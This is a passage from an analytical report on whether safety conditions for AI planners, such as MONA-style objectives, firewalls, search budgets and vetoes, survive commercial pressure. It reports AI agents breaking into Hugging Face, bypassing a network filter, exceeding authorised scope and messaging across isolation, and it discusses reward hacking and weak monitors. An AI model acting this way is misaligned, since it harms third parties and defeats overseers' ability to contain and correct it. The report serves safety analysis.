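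Verification matters most for conditions that cost developers money. If dropping a limit wins customers, each developer has a reason to promise it publicly and drop it privately. Others may then drop it too, even if every developer would have preferred to keep it. The promise is more credible if customers or regulators can check it. A condition that saves its developer money needs much less checking.

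### Pricing a condition in months

The capability lost to a restriction can be expressed as a delay, meaning the time a restricted system takes to reach the level an unrestricted one has already reached. Ability on long tasks is often measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the working time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that horizons double roughly every four months.

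If a limit divides the horizon by $k$ and horizons double every four months, the delay is

$$d = 4\log_2 k \ \text{months}$$

With a doubling time of four months, a limit that halves the horizon sets a developer back four months, and one that cuts it to an eighth sets them back a year. With a doubling time of seven months, the eightfold cut would set them back 21 months. A proportional limit therefore causes a shorter delay when progress is fast, although a four-month delay may matter more to a developer when rivals are moving fast.

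Suppose instead that a rule sets a fixed cap, limiting one developer's systems to eight-hour tasks. If unrestricted systems can handle 16-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months, the developer starts four months behind. A year later, unrestricted systems can handle 128-hour tasks, and the developer is 16 months behind. The delay grows by a month every month, so a fixed cap fails the test of growth even if the delay is small at first.

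These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how much any of the five conditions shortens a system's time horizon, and halving how far a planner looks ahead wouldn't necessarily halve the length of the tasks the whole system can complete. METR, the evaluator that developed the measure, warned in May 2026 that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

### Objectives that stop at the query

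*MONA* does not recommend using its method to train today's systems. It argues that present-day reward hacking does limited harm, so developers should first improve how they monitor for it. The paper expects the method to become useful when monitoring no longer works well enough, but makes an exception for developers who can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. It suggests that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the failures that remain are the ones the monitor can't detect.

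How much capability an agent loses under MONA depends on how capability is measured. A MONA agent earns less of the reward it is scored on, almost by definition, but it can still do the real task better, as in the test-writing experiment. With an imperfect overseer, it may do much worse, as in Heath's runs.

Requiring an overseer's approval should sacrifice more performance as planners overtake their overseers. *MONA* cites "Move 37" in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer who approved moves in advance would probably have rejected it. The researchers still think MONA could produce superhuman performance, because people can recognise some good plans that they couldn't have made. But an agent loses every plan whose merits its overseer can't see, and stronger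 planners find more such plans.

Other developers are moving towards longer horizons. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) treats scoring actions one step at a time as a central failure of agents built on language models. The method it proposes, FLARE, simulates what would follow from each action and chooses by the results of the whole sequence. In simplified form, it explores the action with the highest value of

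$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

where $Q$ combines the results of simulated sequences that begin with action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the action there, and $c$ sets how strongly it favours neglected actions. At the clinic, such a search could notice that a year of cheap orders from one supplier ends in a price rise, provided its world model includes how suppliers behave.

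This argument against query-scoped objectives is weaker than it seems. In a call that covers the whole year, the planner can use FLARE and still assign no value to anything after December. The clinic loses only the benefits that fall outside the call, but competition will tend to lengthen calls until little is left outside them.

### Planners that know less

Drexler's report argues that a translation system can benefit from extensive knowledge of the world while its task stays narrow. He doesn't rely on limiting a service's knowledge to keep it within bounds. Query-scoped objectives therefore seem more likely to survive competition than restricted world models, since developers have a commercial reason to include any knowledge that might help.

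Knowledge of people is particularly useful to a planner. Gwern points out that a navigation program changes the traffic it predicts, because many drivers follow its advice. If it plans each driver's route separately, it can make traffic worse for everyone. Suppose a chain of 30 clinics uses a planner that doesn't account for other buyers' orders, and each clinic orders 400 boxes from the cheapest supplier, which has 8,000. The orders total 12,000, so ten clinics get nothing. A planner that accounted for the other orders would do better, and its advantage would grow with the number of clinics using it.

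Leaving people out of the world model also goes against the direction of development, because researchers want world models to cover more. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as its agent's world model and names that model's limited ability to predict the physical and social worlds as a weakness to fix.

Smaller restrictions are more likely to survive competition. Holding the clinic's consent limit fixed in the planner's model, as in Holtman's design, changes one fact and leaves the rest available. Companies also withhold data for privacy and security, and a planner without access to staff records can't use them to influence staff. An outsider could test such a restriction with the either-or questions described earlier.

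### Separate contexts as a product feature

Developers already separate some model calls because it improves their products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that divides a research question into narrower tasks and gives each to a subagent with its own context window, the text a language model can take in at once. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent. It used about 15 times as many tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat.

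The gain came largely from letting several agents read more material in parallel. It did not require a firewall, and the subagents sent their findings back to the lead agent. A designer who wants performance lets through whatever seems useful, whether or not the outer policy has approved it, as a firewall would require. Anthropic also found that the arrangement works poorly for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Placing a year of glove orders is such a task if each order affects what suppliers charge later.

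Discarding text can also save money. Deng and colleagues keep each task's full history but suggest, as an improvement, retaining only recent tool results. In one of their comparisons, the share of attempts that exceeded the context limit rose to 22.4% for a model that reasoned without any control over its planning. Developers therefore have a reason to discard text, but they would presumably prefer to keep a short summary of whatever might help later, and a firewall should close that kind of channel.

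Outsiders can check part of this condition. A customer could put an invented supplier code in one query and see whether the planner uses it in the next. This test would detect ordinary stored memory but miss a hint in the wording of a proposal. The messages exchanged by OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents in July 2026 also show that isolation can fall far short of what was intended.

### Planning only when it pays

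Search takes computing time, so developers want to limit it even when safety isn't a concern. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* caps the number of actions its search evaluates at each step. A four-step search has 625 possible sequences with five candidates per step, and 100 million with 100 candidates.

A more flexible approach is to train the system to decide when planning is worth the time. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) does this with a controller that chooses between a fast policy, which acts immediately, and a planner with three possible depths. Each action takes one unit of time and each step of planning takes half a unit. Making and carrying out a ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, so acting immediately is better if the fast policy can make the same progress in fewer than 15 moves. The controller receives the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own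 recent choices, but not the state of the environment.

The controller took less total time than any fixed strategy in all five test environments:

| Task | Learned controller | Always act immediately | Best fixed planning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Moving a robot arm round obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
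| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Steering to a goal | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

The tasks were simulated with a perfect world model, and the only objective was to reach the goal quickly. Still, always planning deeply was slower, so a developer might adopt a search budget that adapts to the situation.

Language-model agents show a similar benefit. Deng and colleagues trained a model to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. Across 11 tests, their 30-billion-parameter version answered 71.3% of questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for a competing model of about the same size, and used 51% fewer reasoning tokens than that model. They also limited plans to two steps in the training examples for web browsing, where predictions are unreliable. Removing that limit lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.3%. This analysis used 330 questions, so the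 difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the limit did harm.

*Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) also adapts how far an agent looks ahead. It reports significantly higher success rates on long tasks, and one version needs no further training. All these designs use the budget to improve performance. A system that searches less on easy orders can search more on hard ones, where a strong search is also most likely to find something the designers didn't foresee.

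Training can also loosen a budget that the system sets for itself. After Deng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, their model planned on only slightly more turns, but its plans became 22.8% longer on average. Plans of two or more steps rose from 5.3% of turns to 14.9%. The clinic would miss most of this change if it counted only how often its assistant called the planner.

### When the policy learns to do without the planner

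In another experiment by Labiosa and Hanna, the fast policy learned from the planner's actions. As the policy improved, the controller called the planner less often, and in all three test environments it eventually stopped calling it. The system then gets most of the benefit of planning without the delay, but the limits on the planner become irrelevant.

Some developers never build a separate planner, perhaps partly because present agents use one badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many language-model agents tend not to call a world model offered as a tool, even when it would improve their foresight.

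*Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy itself to forecast. Before acting, the model writes a short forecast of what will happen and a percentage for how likely its plan is to succeed. Teaching this format late in training didn't help. A small, two-billion-parameter model learned to write plausible forecasts with little predictive value, and its average score on seven sets of search questions fell slightly, from 38.2 to 37.4. The researchers then added forecasts to the much larger body of agent records used earlier in training. After this change, teaching the same format raised the score from 39.9 to 41.8. After reinforcement learning, the complete method reached 50.6, compared with 48.4 for the best method they tested without the earlier training on forecasts.

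A gain of about two points is modest, and it comes from one small model. The way the method assigns credit is more important for safety. If $q$ is the model's stated confidence and $I$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, part of the reward for each forecast is

$$I-(q-I)^2$$

With a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64, which trains the model to state its chance of being correct accurately. The policy then receives credit for steps at which this confidence is high. This method deliberately uses the final outcome to reward earlier steps, which MONA prevents. If the clinic trained its assistant this way, with delivery of orders by Friday as the outcome, wording that made the manager more likely to agree would raise the assistant's confidence and receive credit immediately.

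The clinic keeps some control, because it can restrict and check the forecast like any other written reasoning, and a veto in ordinary code still works. But the clinic can't replace the world model without replacing the policy.

The training results also partly support Gwern's critic, who expected most of the intelligence to come from prediction. Deng and colleagues' model scored 66.6% after learning from recorded examples and 72.8% after reinforcement learning. Most of the ability came before reinforcement learning, but developers may compete hardest over the six points it added.

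### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers' decisions show which safety measures they will keep under competition. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

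That change fits the formula. If horizons double every four months, a developer with a four-month lead could halve its system's horizon and still match its closest rival. With a two-month lead, it could cut the horizon by about 29%, and with no lead, it couldn't cut it at all without falling behind. A promise that depends on being ahead is weakest when several developers are close together, which is also when the pressure to drop a condition is greatest.

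Evidence from the summer of 2026 points in the other direction. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

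In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

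These were real setbacks, but most were small compared with those the five conditions would impose. In the earlier illustration, a complete two-week halt would set a company back as much as a limit that shortened the horizon by about 8%, and OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training. The September pause could be a far larger setback, since OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and by early October no end had been reported. None of the announcements committed either company to planners with less search, less information or objectives limited to the current query.

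The companies did pay for containment and obedience to limits on scope, which correspond most closely to the firewall and the veto. This makes commercial sense, because a clinic can't give its bank details to an assistant that exceeds its instructions, however well it plans. The shelved release suggests that developers will sometimes delay a stronger model for this reason, but it was a single decision, made after months of public incidents.

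The incidents also weaken the premise behind *MONA*'s advice, that agents were too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify MONA's drawbacks. They suggest that ordinary monitoring may be enough for a shorter time than it seemed in 2025, though they don't show that MONA would have prevented the break-ins.

The Hugging Face case is discouraging for verification. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier, so outsiders relying on the developer's assurances would have learned nothing in time.

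### The conditions compared

On this evidence, a veto in ordinary code and a search budget that adapts to the task have the best commercial prospects. A query-scoped objective has the weakest prospects because its disadvantage grows as planners improve, few developers have another reason to want it, and checking it requires access to how the system was trained. The table's entries are judgements drawn from the evidence above, since nobody has measured all five conditions on the same system.

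| Condition | Capability cost | Does the cost grow as planning improves? | Do developers want it for their own reasons? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-scoped objective | Loses trial orders and later savings, but can prevent costly reward hacks | Yes, once plans exceed what the overseer can judge | Rarely; *MONA* advises against it for present systems | Only with access to training code and records |
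| Restricted world model | Low for one altered fact, high if the model leaves people out | Yes, if the task depends on what is missing | Partly, for privacy and data security | Partly; tests can expose forbidden knowledge but can't rule it out |
| Information firewall | Low for separable tasks, high for connected ones | Probably, as tasks get longer | They want separate contexts, but also useful summaries passing between them | Partly; planted facts reveal stored memory but not hidden hints |
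| Search budget | Low, and sometimes negative when scores or predictions are poor | Yes for a fixed cap, less for one that adapts | Yes, to save time and computing | Partly; they can count computation but not planning skill absorbed in training |
| Veto | Low for a check in code, high if a person approves every action | Yes for a person, little for code | Yes, for actions with serious consequences | Mostly; they can submit forbidden requests and inspect the code, but can't tell whether a manager reads what he approves |
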